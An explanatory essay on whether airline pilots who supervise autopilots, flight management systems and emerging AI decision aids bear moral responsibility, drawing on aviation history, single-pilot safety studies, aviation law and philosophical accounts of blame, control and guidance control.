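# Moral responsibility when pilots supervise automated aircraft

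## How pilots came to supervise aircraft

Airline pilots once steered their aircraft by hand for most of a flight. Automation, meaning any machine system that does a task a crew member would otherwise do, now does nearly all of the steering, while two pilots set its targets and watch the results. The law still gives one of them, the pilot in command, final authority over and responsibility for the flight. Moral responsibility differs from legal responsibility in that people bear it when others would be justified in praising or blaming them for an act, an omission or an outcome. Whether a pilot who hardly touches the controls can bear moral responsibility depends a good deal on what the pilot's work consists of, which changed gradually as one system after another entered the cockpit.

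### What each system took over

The autopilot was the first step towards pilots supervising aircraft. In 1914 the American inventor Lawrence Sperry flew past a crowd near Paris with his hands in the air while gyroscopes held his aircraft level. Later autopilots could also hold a heading and an altitude, follow a radio beam towards the runway and, on some aircraft, land in fog. The pilot no longer had to make constant small corrections, but the crew still had to work out where they were, choose the heading and altitude, and set the engine power.

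The autothrottle took over control of engine thrust. It adjusts thrust to hold a speed that the crew selects, or to hold a setting that suits the phase of flight, such as climb power. Speed also depends on the angle of the nose, so the autopilot and autothrottle have to divide the job of controlling it. In level flight, the autothrottle usually holds the speed. In a descent with the engines at idle, the autopilot holds it by raising or lowering the nose. A pilot flying by hand knows which method is in use from moving the stick or the thrust levers, but a supervising pilot has to read it from short labels on a display showing each system's current mode.

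The flight management system, which airlines began to use widely in the 1980s, is a computer that stores the planned route, calculates the aircraft's position, predicts fuel use and arrival times, and works out where to climb and descend. It sends the resulting targets to the autopilot and autothrottle, which don't contain a route themselves. At first, crews typed in the route and checked it. Now, as Mohrmann describes in *Solving the brittleness problem* (2026), an airline's dispatchers can send the plan to the aircraft over a wireless link, at the gate or in the air. The system then calculates take-off performance and sets up the automatic flight systems, and the crew's job is mostly to confirm.

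Fly-by-wire changed how pilots fly by hand. On older airliners, cables and hydraulics linked the pilot's controls to the moving surfaces on the wings and tail. On a fly-by-wire aircraft, the controls send electrical signals to computers, which calculate how far each surface should move. The Airbus A320, which entered service in 1988, was the first airliner with digital fly-by-wire. The computers can also enforce limits, which engineers call envelope protection. In normal operation, an A320 pilot who pulls the stick fully back gets as much lift as the wing can safely give without stalling. Certain failures remove some of these protections, so the crew has to know which rules the computers are applying at any moment.

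Automation also spread to the handling of faults. Mohrmann mentions central warning displays that detect a failure and bring up its checklist, and electronic checklists that sense whether the crew has completed an item. In his rough chronology, machines took over carrying out actions from about the 1950s, generating options from the 1960s and selecting among them from the 1990s, which left monitoring to the pilot. The dates are loose, since Sperry's autopilot is four decades older than the first of them and airliners had central warning displays in the 1980s. But the order matches the history above, in which machines handled the aircraft well before they planned its route.

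Almost all of this automation follows rules that engineers wrote in advance. Systems that use machine learning or other AI methods are only now reaching the airline cockpit, where older automation has already turned the pilot's job into supervision.

### Supervisory control

The theory behind supervising automated machines came from undersea work. In the 1970s, divers were near the greatest depths they could survive, and nobody could build a robot that could do varied underwater work alone. In *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, Sheridan and Verplank (1978) reviewed ways a person might operate a vehicle's arms and sensors from a distance, paying particular attention to an intermediate arrangement called supervisory control. Under this arrangement, a computer runs the machine for short periods in restricted conditions, while a person sets its goals, watches it work and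 intervenes when needed.

In an experimental system at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, for example, the operator could teach a mechanical arm to take a nut off a bolt by storing a short series of commands: grip the nut, turn it half a turn, pull, and repeat if the arm still detected resistance. The operator then pressed one button and watched. The operator could pull the control stick to return the arm to manual control at once, or press another button to stop it.

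The same description fits a pilot who enters an altitude, watches the autopilot climb to it and disconnects the autopilot if the aircraft fails to level off. In *Supervisory Control Systems*, Sheridan, Fischhoff and colleagues (1983) counted controlling aircraft among such jobs, along with running nuclear and chemical plants. They noted that the operator's decisions in these jobs can have very serious consequences. Good performance, on their account, depends on taking in a lot of information quickly and drawing fairly complex inferences from it, and very little on manual skill.

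Sheridan and Verplank also gave the field a scale of ten levels, running from a person who does everything to a computer that does everything. A single scale has an obvious weakness. Two systems can sit at the same level although one gathers information for the pilot and the other moves the controls. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, therefore divided a task into four stages:

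1. acquiring information
2. analysing it
3. choosing an action
4. carrying the action out

Designers can automate each stage to a different degree. Parasuraman and colleagues intended the model to help designers decide which functions to automate and how far, and they stressed that automation changes people's work as well as replacing some of it.

### One descent, flown three ways

To illustrate the stages, suppose an airliner is cruising at 36,000 feet and the air traffic controller wants it at 10,000 feet by a certain point on its route.

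Suppose first that the pilot flies by hand, with basic instruments. The pilot acquires the information by reading the altitude, speed and distance to the point, and by asking about the wind, then analyses it with mental arithmetic. A common rule of thumb allows three nautical miles for every thousand feet, so losing 26,000 feet takes 78 miles, plus perhaps ten more to slow down. The pilot chooses to start down 88 miles out, or a little earlier if there is a tailwind. To carry out that choice, the pilot closes the throttles, lowers the nose and holds the speed. At seven miles a minute over the ground, the aircraft has to lose about 2,300 feet a minute. A pilot who sees only 1,800 on the dial knows straight away that the aircraft is descending too slowly, because the pilot made the plan a few minutes before.

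Today the flight management system takes the position and speed from the aircraft's sensors, combines them with the forecast winds and calculates where the descent should begin. The crew reads the clearance back to the controller, sets 10,000 feet on a panel and checks that the restriction appears in the computer. At the calculated point, the autothrottle brings the engines to idle and the autopilot lowers the nose. The crew still partly decides how the aircraft descends, by accepting the calculated profile or overriding it. They also compare the aircraft's actual path with the one it should be following. If the controller offers a short cut that removes 20 miles from the route, the aircraft is suddenly too high, and a pilot has to notice and correct this, for instance by extending the speedbrakes, the panels on the wings that add drag.

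In another version of this arrival, there is a thunderstorm near the route and a system recommends the plan. The system collects data on weather, traffic, fuel and runway conditions. It compares several routes and proposes starting the descent 15 miles early, passing west of the storm and asking for a different runway. If the crew accepts, the flight management system and autopilot carry out the plan as before. The third stage still formally belongs to the crew, but they did not search for the options and may not know which ones the system discarded. To test the proposal properly, they would have to redo some of the analysis that the system was supposed to save them.

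No airliner in service works quite like this, but development is moving in that direction. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) describes FOR-DEC AI, a cockpit system intended to help crews compare options while the pilot makes the decision. The name echoes FORDEC, a routine airlines already teach for decisions under pressure: facts, options, risks and benefits, decision, execution, check. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) classes AI-based systems by how much of such a sequence they take over.

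### From five crew members to two

Each time a machine took over a specialist's task in the cockpit, the pilots took on the job of checking the machine. In the 1950s, a cockpit could hold a captain, a copilot, a flight engineer, a navigator and a radio operator, according to Forbes' *Da li će putnički avioni sa jednim pilotom postati stvarnost*, a Bosnian-language survey of the single-pilot debate. The radio operator left when voice radio became good enough for pilots to speak to controllers themselves. On-board navigation equipment replaced the navigator, who had plotted the aircraft's position from the stars and radio signals. The flight engineer stayed longest, monitoring fuel, engines, electrics and hydraulics from a separate panel, until automatic monitoring allowed the airliners of the 1980s to fly without one.

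The two pilots who remained share the work by function. The pilot flying manages the flight path, by hand or through the autopilot. The pilot monitoring checks the flight path and the other pilot's actions, and usually handles the radio and reads the checklists. Airlines used to call this role "pilot not flying". The captain and the first officer often swap functions from one flight to the next, but the captain remains in command. The captain is therefore often the pilot monitoring, and on those flights supervises a colleague who is supervising the automation.

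Pilots fly by hand for two to seven minutes of an average flight, according to a talk by Amy Pritchett, an aerospace engineer at Pennsylvania State University, summarised in the Volpe Center's *Rethinking the Human-Autonomy Architecture* (2017). The summary gives no data behind the figure, so it is best taken as an order of magnitude. On a two-hour flight it would be between 2 and 6 percent of the time. Pritchett said pilots spend the rest of the flight managing, which means looking outside, talking to air traffic control and their airline, and staying ready for the few minutes in which they will fly. She also thought that supervising an autopilot is easier for someone who often does the autopilot's job. If she is right, the decline in manual practice may weaken pilots' monitoring as well as their flying skills.

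### Proposals for one pilot

Some manufacturers would like to reduce the crew again. Forbes reports that Airbus and Dassault asked EASA in 2017 to examine whether commercial flights could operate with a single pilot. European rules currently require two pilots on commercial flights in any jet, and in any aircraft with more than nine passenger seats. EASA distinguishes two proposals. In extended minimum-crew operations, one pilot would fly alone during the cruise while the other rests. In single-pilot operations, which might follow later, one pilot would fly alone from departure to arrival. Both would have to be at least as safe as flying with two pilots, and help from the ground and better cockpit design would make up for the absent pilot.

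The purpose of the cruise proposal is disputed. Long flights now carry extra pilots so that crew members can rest in turn, and manufacturers hope to need fewer of them. The European Cockpit Association (ECA), which represents pilots, says the aim is to extend the legal limits on how long a crew may fly. *Final report on risk assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs* (Rutten, Zon and Roelen, 2025), a study that EASA commissioned from the Dutch and German aerospace centres, gives this claim some support. An annex defines the concept as extending flight time by means of rest on board. But the economic chapter assumes that the limits will stay the same, so it predicts no gain from longer duty periods.

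To assess safety, Rutten and colleagues compared one-pilot cruise with ordinary two-pilot flying, scenario by scenario. They drew on earlier literature, industry interviews, a large survey and two simulator experiments. One experiment used an Airbus A320 simulator to study fatigue, boredom and sleep inertia, the grogginess that follows waking. The other used an A350 simulator to study normal flight and system failures. In the concept they tested, the resting pilot was away for 150 minutes, including time to wake up and be briefed.

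Illness was one difficulty. A colleague in the next seat can notice odd inputs, sweating or a change of skin colour, and ask what is wrong. In one simulation study, it took 90 seconds on average to detect an incapacitated pilot. Rutten and colleagues found no sensor system that matched a human observer, especially when the incapacity was partial or subtle. Toilet breaks were another difficulty. The pilot at the controls has to stay strapped in for the whole period, but healthy pilots go on average only a little over two hours between breaks.

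Sleep inertia bears more directly on command. Earlier research suggested that it can last up to 35 minutes. The A320 experiment found no effect on crews' performance after an interrupted rest, but it had few participants, and crews reported trouble coming back together as a team. In the experiments on failures, most pilots struggled to follow the rule that a woken colleague should wait for a recovery period before helping. They thought this especially unrealistic when the woken pilot was the pilot in command, who would still be responsible for the flight while under instruction not to intervene.

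A lone pilot would also have no colleague to cross-check with, whereas two pilots each verify what the other has done. A machine could do some of the predictable checks, but the pilot would have to do the rest on their own work, and a person who has misunderstood a situation is likely to misunderstand it again. Rutten and colleagues knew of no technical or procedural remedy.

The researchers concluded that nobody can currently demonstrate a level of safety equal to that of two pilots. EASA adopted the conclusion on its project page, noting that it is based on current cockpit design and holds within the limits of the research. This is a weaker claim than saying that one-pilot cruise is dangerous. The study could not assess the manufacturers' planned systems because the manufacturers had not given the researchers details of them, and the burden of proof lies with those who want the change.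 Communications of the ACM's *Can AI Replace Copilots on Passenger Jets?* described the outcome as a retreat by the agency, while EASA said the outcome was expected. EASA plans to develop the new cockpit technology in two-pilot operations first, and to consider smaller crews only if experience there shows a safety benefit.

Flying a whole trip with one pilot raises the same problems, but with no sleeping colleague to wake. *Report on the preliminary safety risk identification for SiPOs* (Rutten, Roelen and van Droogenbroeck, 2025) cites American accident data for 1980 to 1989 that show how much the second pilot can matter. Charter and other on-demand flights had 32 cases of pilot incapacitation and 32 deaths, all of them in single-pilot operations. Scheduled airlines had 51 cases, and the other pilot recovered the aircraft safely. The contrast is large, though the figures are old and the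 two kinds of flying differ in many ways.

It is still undecided who or what would replace the second pilot. A flight attendant with some pilot training could act as a reserve, though keeping that person's skills current would be difficult. An operator on the ground could watch several flights and assist one when needed, which would require a secure and reliable data link. Automation could also take over the role entirely. Pilots' representatives doubt that it would cope in a serious emergency, and an incident described in Communications of the ACM illustrates their concern. In 2010 an engine exploded on a Qantas A380 with 469 people aboard, and debris cut hundreds of cables. Some of the automated messages that followed advised the crew to move fuel from intact tanks into damaged ones. The crew disregarded this advice and landed safely.

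Rutten and colleagues reason that for an airliner to survive the incapacity of its only pilot, it would have to be able to fly itself, choose an airport and land there. Its pilot would mainly monitor, and would be on board to make decisions when something unforeseen happens, perhaps after hours of uneventful flight. The researchers add that the effect of such a sudden rise in workload on the quality of those decisions is not yet fully understood.

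## What it means to hold a pilot responsible

When a supervised flight goes wrong, people often say that the captain was responsible. They may mean that the safety of the flight was the captain's job, that something the captain did led to the accident, that the captain should face a penalty, or that the captain deserves blame. A captain can be responsible in some of these ways but not others, so it helps to have a separate name for each.

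### Hart's ship's captain

In the 1960s, the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart distinguished the meanings of "responsible" with an invented story about a sea captain, which Karin Boxer quotes in full in her chapter of Pulman's *Hart on Responsibility*. The captain is responsible for the safety of his passengers and crew, but he gets drunk every night of the voyage and is responsible for the loss of the ship. He is rumoured to be insane, but doctors consider him responsible for his actions. A criminal court finds him responsible for his negligence, and a civil court finds him responsible for the lost lives and property. He always insists that the winter storms were responsible. Hart adds that he is morally responsible for the deaths.

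Hart counted four kinds of responsibility in the story. Role responsibility consists of the duties that come with a person's position. Hart used "role" loosely enough to cover two friends on a mountaineering trip who agree that one will look after the food and the other the maps. But he did not think every duty counts. Few people would call a soldier's duty to present arms on command one of his responsibilities. Hart's best guess was that responsibilities are the more complex duties, which need care or attention over a long period. Supervising an automated flight fits this description well, since a captain may have nothing to do for an hour and still have a duty to pay attention.

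Causal responsibility means having contributed to an outcome. People, storms and software errors can all be causally responsible, and this does not by itself imply blame.

Capacity responsibility concerns the mental abilities a person must have to be fairly held responsible for anything. In *Responsibility without consciousness*, Lacey (2015) identifies two as central to Hart's argument, the ability to understand the considerations that bear on an action and the ability to control one's own behaviour. A pilot who has just woken from deep sleep may briefly have less of both.

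Hart's remaining kind, liability responsibility, has a legal and a moral form. The legal form is being subject to a penalty or a duty to pay compensation, which is what "liability" usually means. The moral form is moral responsibility, or at least the part of it that concerns blame.

The story also contains the remark that the captain behaved irresponsibly. Hart explained this through role responsibility: a responsible person takes their duties seriously. Boxer argues that this is a separate meaning of responsibility, because a person must already have a responsibility before they can behave irresponsibly. Her point applies to supervision, since a captain who stops watching the instruments still has the duty to watch them, which is why others can criticise the lapse.

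A captain already has role responsibility at the gate, because it is forward-looking and concerns what the captain should see to. Blame is backward-looking, so it arises only after something has happened. Accountability, the obligation to explain and justify one's conduct to others, connects the two. After an accident, an investigator or an injured passenger can ask how the captain carried out the duties of the role without first deciding whether the captain was at fault.

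### Control, knowledge and excuses

Philosophers usually set two conditions for moral responsibility, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility* (2018). The control condition requires that the person had suitable control over what others blame them for. The knowledge, or epistemic, condition requires that they knew, or should have known, what they were doing and what might follow.

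*Legal and Moral Responsibility* (Duff, 2009) illustrates the roles of control and knowledge with a guest who breaks a valuable vase in someone's hall. If a child ran down the hall and knocked the guest into the vase, the guest had no control over breaking it. If the owner had just put the vase behind a door that the guest then opened, the guest did not know it was there and had no reason to expect it. In both cases, the guest helped to cause the damage but is not to blame for it.

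The words "should have known" limit ignorance as a defence. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a man presses what he takes to be a light switch. It starts a treadmill, and a woman standing on it falls and breaks her arm. His mistake would normally excuse him. But if he failed to read a conspicuous warning sign above the button, he may be to blame for not knowing, and most philosophers think that blameworthy ignorance does not fully excuse. The conditions of control and knowledge are both harder to apply to a supervising pilot, because the pilot's control is indirect and much of the pilot's knowledge comes from the automated system.

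Someone who has caused harm can avoid blame by offering a justification or an excuse. A person who offers a justification admits the act but argues that it was right in the circumstances, while a person who offers an excuse admits that the act was bad but argues that they were not at fault, or only partly. In an example from the philosopher J. L. Austin (1956), someone who drops a tea tray because an emotional storm was about to break out has a justification, and someone who drops it because there was a wasp has an excuse. Similarly, a captain who injures a passenger by braking hard to avoid a truck on the runway has a justification, and a captain whose brakes seize without warning has an excuse.

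Neither defence removes accountability, which Duff calls "answerability". He gives the example of a driver who runs into a parked car. The car's owner should not blame the driver straight away, but can expect an explanation, and can criticise a driver who shrugs and walks off. The driver may have swerved to miss a small boy, or the steering may have failed even though the driver had maintained the car carefully. Until the driver gives an explanation like these, the owner may presume that the driver is to blame.

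Not every justification or excuse clears a person of blame. Swerving to avoid a snail does not justify hitting a car. A driver whose steering failed could not have avoided the collision at that moment, but is still to blame for never having had the steering checked. This reasoning matters for supervising pilots because a captain who could do nothing in the last ten seconds before an accident may still be to blame for not watching during the ten minutes before that.

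### The pilot in command in law

Under American law, the captain, or pilot in command, is "directly responsible for, and is the final authority as to, the operation" of the aircraft (*Responsibility and authority of the pilot in command*, Code of Federal Regulations, title 14, section 91.3). In an in-flight emergency that requires immediate action, the pilot may break any rule in part 91 of the regulations as far as the emergency requires. The head of the Federal Aviation Administration can then ask for a written report. For scheduled airlines, the Code of Federal Regulations (2014) also gives the pilot in command authority over the other crew members and responsibility for the safety of everyone on board, the cargo and the aeroplane.

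A pilot can be directly responsible for a flight without being solely responsible for it. Under a related rule on US airlines' international services, the airline is responsible for operational control, which means authority over starting, conducting and ending a flight.

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations agency that sets standards for international flying, takes a similar position. Under ICAO's *Annex 2* (2024), the pilot in command is responsible for operating the aircraft by the rules of the air "whether manipulating the controls or not". This covers a captain whose first officer is flying and one who has engaged the autopilot, so in law a supervising pilot has the same responsibility as one who steers. The pilot in command may depart from the rules only when safety makes it absolutely necessary. The American test is slightly different because it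 requires an emergency but does not mention absolute necessity.

Annex 2 also contains duties that mostly concern knowing and watching. Before a flight, the pilot in command must become familiar with all available information relevant to it. For flights away from the airport, this includes studying the weather and planning an alternative in case the crew cannot complete the flight as intended. In the air, nothing in the rules relieves the pilot in command of the responsibility to take whatever action will best avert a collision, including manoeuvres based on advice from an onboard collision avoidance system. ICAO adds in a note that crews should watch for other aircraft on every type of flight and in every class of airspace.

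These rules bind states, and they reach pilots through national law. Oman's Civil Aviation Authority, for example, repeats the sentence about the pilot in command verbatim in its *Rules of the Air* (2026). In *Criminal liability of pilots in aviation accident cases*, Choi (2025) traces the link between such rules and punishment to a draft convention of 1910. Its drafters wanted states to punish violations whether or not an accident followed, because they thought nothing would be more dangerous than letting people believe they could ignore the rules as long as they were lucky. On this approach, a pilot can be legally liable without being causally responsible for any harm.

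### Keeping a lookout under autopilot

In 1949, a federal court in Ohio had to decide what a pilot still owes to others when the autopilot is flying. On the morning of 18 July 1947, an army Black Widow fighter on autopilot was crossing an established airway at 220 miles an hour when it hit an Aeronca Cub, a small private aircraft, over Wauseon, Ohio. The collision killed the Cub's pilot, Walter Hyde, 23, and his passenger, Joanne Kyle, 18. The army pilot said that he had looked in every direction at 15-second intervals and had never seen the Cub. He did not know that he had hit another aircraft until he returned to base.

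In *Brouse v. United States*, Judge Freed (1949) held that those in charge of an aircraft under "robot control" cannot avoid the duty to keep a proper and constant lookout. He found that the army aircraft's crew had failed to keep one and had also broken safety rules, and that the collision would not have happened with a proper lookout. He did not explain whether he disbelieved the pilot's account or thought that looking every 15 seconds was not often enough. At 220 miles an hour, the fighter would have covered about nine-tenths of a mile between looks.

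The ruling makes the duty clear but is limited evidence about blame. The plaintiffs sued the United States, not the pilot, under an act that lets people claim compensation for the negligence of federal employees. The court ordered the government to pay $19,882.50 in all for the two deaths and the destroyed Cub. Judge Freed did not need to decide how much personal blame the pilot deserved, because a negligence case compares someone's conduct with a standard of reasonable care, and a pilot can fall short of that standard for more or less forgivable reasons.

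The autopilot of 1947 could steer but could not see other aircraft, so keeping lookout was left entirely to the pilot. *Brouse* is therefore good authority for the view that a pilot keeps the duties that a machine has not taken over. It gives less guidance about a system that also does some of the looking. In *Praise the Machine! Punish the Human!*, Elish and Hwang (2015) studied the history of autopilot and cruise control and found a persistent focus on human responsibility, even as automation replaced more of what people did. *Brouse* fits this pattern, though in that case only the pilot could keep lookout.

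### One injury and two captains

Suppose an airliner is descending with the autopilot on. The first officer is the pilot flying and the captain is the pilot monitoring. The flight management system proposed a descent path, and both pilots accepted it. The aircraft descends much too steeply for part of the way because of a software error. It speeds up, and the autopilot raises the nose sharply to keep it below its speed limit. A cabin attendant in the rear galley falls and breaks an ankle.

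In one version of the story, a careful captain compared the altitudes and distances on the display with the chart and her own mental arithmetic before accepting the path. Everything agreed, because the error affected the path the autopilot flew and not the one on the display. She had about two seconds between the first sign of trouble and the fall. In the other version, the display showed the steep section for six minutes, and the captain could have noticed it at a glance, but he was reading messages on his phone.

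| Kind of responsibility | Careful captain | Inattentive captain |
|---|---|---|
| Role | Yes: the attendant's safety is part of her job | Yes, for the same reason |
| Causal | In part: she accepted the descent | In part: he accepted the descent and did not correct it |
| Capacity | Yes | Yes |
| Accountability | Yes: she has to explain what she checked | Yes: he has to explain why he missed the error |
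| Liability | Depends on the country, but negligence would be hard to prove | Depends on the country, but negligence would be easy to prove |
| Moral responsibility | No | Yes, though others may share it |

The software error is also causally responsible, like the storms in Hart's story. It makes no sense to blame the error itself, but the people who wrote or tested the software may be to blame for it. The first officer still has duties as the pilot flying, even though the captain has final authority.

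The careful captain meets neither condition for blame. She could not reasonably have known about the error, and she had no real chance to prevent the fall in two seconds. It is less clear whether she has an excuse or a justification. *Justifications and Excuses* (Baron, 2004) describes a long disagreement about people who act on a reasonable but mistaken belief. If the captain has only an excuse, she was wrong to accept the descent but should not be blamed for it. If she has a justification, she did what a good captain should do with the evidence she had, and instructors should not teach other captains to do otherwise. Baron treats justification as more about agents than about actions, which leaves room for concluding that the captain was justified.

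A captain can also be blameless despite having full control and knowledge. Suppose the descent was normal, but the careful captain saw another aircraft ahead, disconnected the autopilot and pulled up hard, knowing that someone in the cabin might fall. She would have injured the attendant by a deliberate act, but with good justification.

### Whether final authority brings blame with it

The careful captain had final authority over the flight and did nothing blameworthy, so authority does not seem to be enough for blame. Captains accept command voluntarily, knowing that the law makes them directly responsible for the operation of the aircraft, and they receive rank and pay for it. Even if they have also agreed to take the blame, that agreement can settle only which burdens they will bear. An airline could make every captain pay a fine after any injury, but this would not mean that the careful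 captain had done something wrong.

Duff makes a related point about strict liability in criminal law, where a court can convict someone who was not at fault. Under a British act of 1964, a person who reasonably mistook a banned drug for baking powder was guilty of possessing it. Supporters of such laws argue that requiring proof of what a person knew lengthens trials and weakens deterrence. Duff replies that a conviction condemns the person as a wrongdoer, and that it is unjust to condemn someone because of facts they could not have been expected to know.

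Duff also discusses British food safety law, which comes closer to the captain's position. A prosecutor has to prove only that a shopkeeper sold unsafe food, and the shopkeeper can then avoid conviction by proving that they took all reasonable precautions. Duff thinks everyday morality works in a similar way, since people who cause harm owe an explanation even when it was an accident. A captain's accountability is wider still, because command covers the work of other people and machines. The captain may have to explain an event that they neither caused nor could have prevented. Section 91.3 has the same structure on a small scale, since it lets a pilot break a rule in an emergency but requires a written explanation if asked. Aviation's "just culture" policies, which spare people punishment for honest mistakes, also depend on hearing the explanation before judging the person.

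Final authority affects blame indirectly, by adding to a captain's duties. A passenger who notices that the descent feels odd and keeps quiet has done little wrong, but a captain who notices it can intervene, has a duty to consider doing so, and will be to blame for ignoring it without a good reason. Legal authority therefore widens the range of failures for which a captain might deserve blame, but blaming the captain still requires showing that they failed and had no excuse.

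### Keeping authority and accountability together

Pilots' associations worry that AI-based systems will take decisions away from crews but leave crews accountable for them. The ECA and the International Federation of Air Line Pilots' Associations (IFALPA) argue in their joint position paper of December 2025, *Artificial Intelligence in civil aviation*, that as long as pilots remain accountable for the outcomes of AI-assisted decisions, they must keep a matching degree of control, understanding and authority.

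A system should therefore offer the pilot several options rather than a single fixed outcome, and show how it selected them and the estimated confidence in each. The pilot should choose among them or reject them all, be the one to start any action, and be able to override any automation that uses the system's output. It should be possible afterwards to reconstruct what the system showed the pilot at any given time, which would help someone like the careful captain explain herself.

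The European Cockpit Association (ECA) and IFALPA also warn that if crews shared decisions with a system, it might become unclear who was liable, and pilots might then try to avoid liability instead of seeking the best outcome. A captain who would rather land at the nearest airport, for instance, might follow a recommendation to fly to another one because that would be easier to defend at an inquiry. The ECA had raised a similar worry a few months earlier in *Safeguarding Pilot Authority as a Cornerstone of Air Transport Safety*, which describes the pilot as the "safety conscience" of air transport. It argued there that pilots are sometimes blamed for failures in the wider system, and that fear of litigation may stop them from acting when a situation is ambiguous. The paper overstates American law by citing section 91.3(a) for a general power to break rules for safety. The power is in section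 91.3(b), and it applies only in emergencies that require immediate action.

The associations' principle is strong as a claim about fairness, because control and understanding are close to the two conditions for moral responsibility. But it does not show that authority has to stay with the crew, because an airline or regulator could also satisfy it by moving accountability to whoever has control, such as the manufacturer. To rule this out, the associations also need the claim that pilots make better final decisions than machines. They support it by appealing to human creativity and intuition in unforeseen situations, but they give no evidence of how often these qualities save flights. The associations also represent pilots, whose jobs depend on the answer, though this does not make their argument wrong.

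The crew can also keep legal authority without having much control. The careful captain was free to override the autopilot at any moment, but she had two seconds to do it and no earlier sign that she should. A captain who wakes during one-pilot cruise and has orders not to intervene yet would be in a similar position. In both cases the captain would formally hold both authority and accountability, but it would still be unfair to blame the captain for what happened.

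## Control without steering

The simplest argument against blaming a supervising pilot has two premises:

1. People are to blame for an outcome only if they had control over it.
2. A supervising pilot does not control what the automation does.

If both premises are true, a supervising pilot is never to blame for what the automation does. The captain who read messages on his phone during a dangerously steep descent would be as blameless as the one who had checked everything and had two seconds to react. Hardly anyone would accept that, so something in the argument must be wrong.

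The control condition, the claim that blame requires control, has a lot in its favour. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Luck* (2004), many people have thought that immunity to luck is part of the essence of morality. In an example from an older version of the entry, two drivers take every precaution, but a dog runs in front of one car and dies. People are reluctant to blame that driver more than the other, because neither had any control over the dog.

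### Omissions and earlier choices

The argument that blame requires control, and that a supervising pilot has none, looks sound only because "control" changes its meaning between the two premises. Blame does not require control in the sense of bringing something about by one's own movements. A lifeguard who reads a magazine while a swimmer drowns did not control the waves or the swimmer, but she is to blame because it was her job to prevent the death and she could have done so. Blame may well require control in a sense that includes the power to prevent something, but a supervising pilot often has that power. The captain on his phone, for example, could have disconnected the autopilot at any time in six minutes.

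A person is blameworthy for failing to prevent harm only if they had a duty to act, a real opportunity to do so, and some way of knowing that action was needed. A captain has that duty on every flight because they are in command, but they may not have the opportunity or a way of knowing that they need to act.

A person may also be to blame for lacking the power to prevent a harm, like the driver who never had the steering checked. Philosophers call this tracing. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) gives the example of a drunk driver who is too incapacitated to be responsible for his driving at the moment of the crash. His responsibility traces back to his choice to drink when he knew he would be driving. If someone had secretly drugged his tea, he would have made no such choice. Similarly, a captain who falls asleep during a descent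 may be to blame if he spent his rest period at a party. If his roster gave him no chance to sleep, responsibility traces back to whoever wrote the roster.

Tracing needs limits, because almost every accident follows from an earlier choice, such as the captain's choice to become a pilot, accept the flight or engage the autopilot. The drunk driver is to blame because he could foresee, when he started drinking, that his driving would be dangerous. But engaging an autopilot is usually reasonable and what the airline expects. Blame could more plausibly be traced to a captain's decision not to read a bulletin warning of a fault in the descent software.

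### Guidance control

The claim that a supervising pilot lacks control also depends on what control is. In a 1998 book, the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza distinguished regulative control, the power to do one thing or another, from guidance control. People have guidance control when an action comes from their own way of deciding and that way of deciding responds to reasons. They argued that moral responsibility requires only guidance control.

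Their case rests on a type of thought experiment that Harry Frankfurt introduced in 1969. In an aviation version, a pilot sees a storm ahead and turns left to avoid it. Unknown to her, a fault in the flight controls would have turned the aircraft left even if she had tried to turn right. She could not have taken the aircraft anywhere else, but she turned left for good reasons and deserves credit for it. Philosophers still dispute such cases. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, even those who think responsibility is compatible with determinism disagree about whether it requires freedom to do otherwise.

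Guidance control has two conditions. The person must decide in a way that lets them recognise strong reasons and act on them in a broad enough range of circumstances. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven mention a man with agoraphobia who sees someone in the street who needs help and knows he ought to go out, but finds it extremely difficult. His fear makes him insufficiently responsive to a reason he accepts. The way of deciding must also be the person's own, meaning they understand that their decisions affect the world and that others may praise or blame them for the effects. Someone who tosses a coin to settle an important question cannot blame the coin for the result, because they chose that method.

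A captain who watches the autopilot fly a descent keeps deciding to leave it engaged. If she would disconnect it on seeing the aircraft drop below its planned path, then she has guidance control over leaving it engaged, and the descent continues partly because she judges that it should. She can have this control without steering, but only if she has access to the reasons for intervening. A captain whose display shows a false path may be excellent at responding to reasons and still have no guidance control over the error, because nothing she can see would give her a reason to intervene.

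### The captain and the first officer

A captain can be responsible for a flight path that a colleague is steering. Suppose a first officer who is flying descends below the minimum safe altitude, and the captain notices and says nothing. The captain is partly to blame for what follows, even though the first officer was at the controls. So the fact that an autopilot is steering cannot be enough to remove the captain's responsibility.

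But a first officer, unlike an autopilot, can answer for what she did. An investigator can ask her why she descended, and she can explain, admit a mistake, or argue that she was right. Kozlovski (2025), in *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control*, distinguishes between being a fair target for blame, being in a position to explain a decision, and acting in a way that expresses one's own values. A first officer can be responsible in all three ways, while an autopilot can at most leave a record that helps someone else explain what happened.

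A captain and a first officer who both miss an altitude restriction can share the blame, but an autopilot cannot take a share. If the autopilot flies through the restriction, any blame must belong to people, such as the crew or the designers, and it may be that nobody is to blame. Philosophers speak of a responsibility gap when someone seems to deserve blame for a harm but no one meets the conditions for it. It would be unfair to close the gap by giving the captain the share that a first officer would have had, merely because the captain is the one in the cockpit who can be questioned.

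In another respect, the difference between a first officer and an autopilot counts against the captain. If a first officer suddenly and deliberately pushes the nose down, that is her own choice, and a captain who had no warning is not responsible for it. An autopilot has no will of its own, so a captain who knew that it behaved badly in strong gusts and engaged it in them anyway can't attribute the result to someone else's decision.

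### Supervising well and the outcome

A captain's role responsibility is to supervise well, and she can meet or fail to meet it whether or not the flight has an accident. Another captain who reads his phone for the same six minutes on the same route, but whose software has no error, is just as negligent as the captain whose cabin attendant broke an ankle. Yet few people would ever hear about it, and those who did would probably judge him less harshly. This is a case of moral luck, in which people judge someone partly on factors beyond that person's control.

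It seems fair to blame the two captains equally for not watching. The captain whose attendant was injured has to explain the injury and may also owe the attendant an apology and help, but his bad luck in having faulty software did not make him a worse supervisor.

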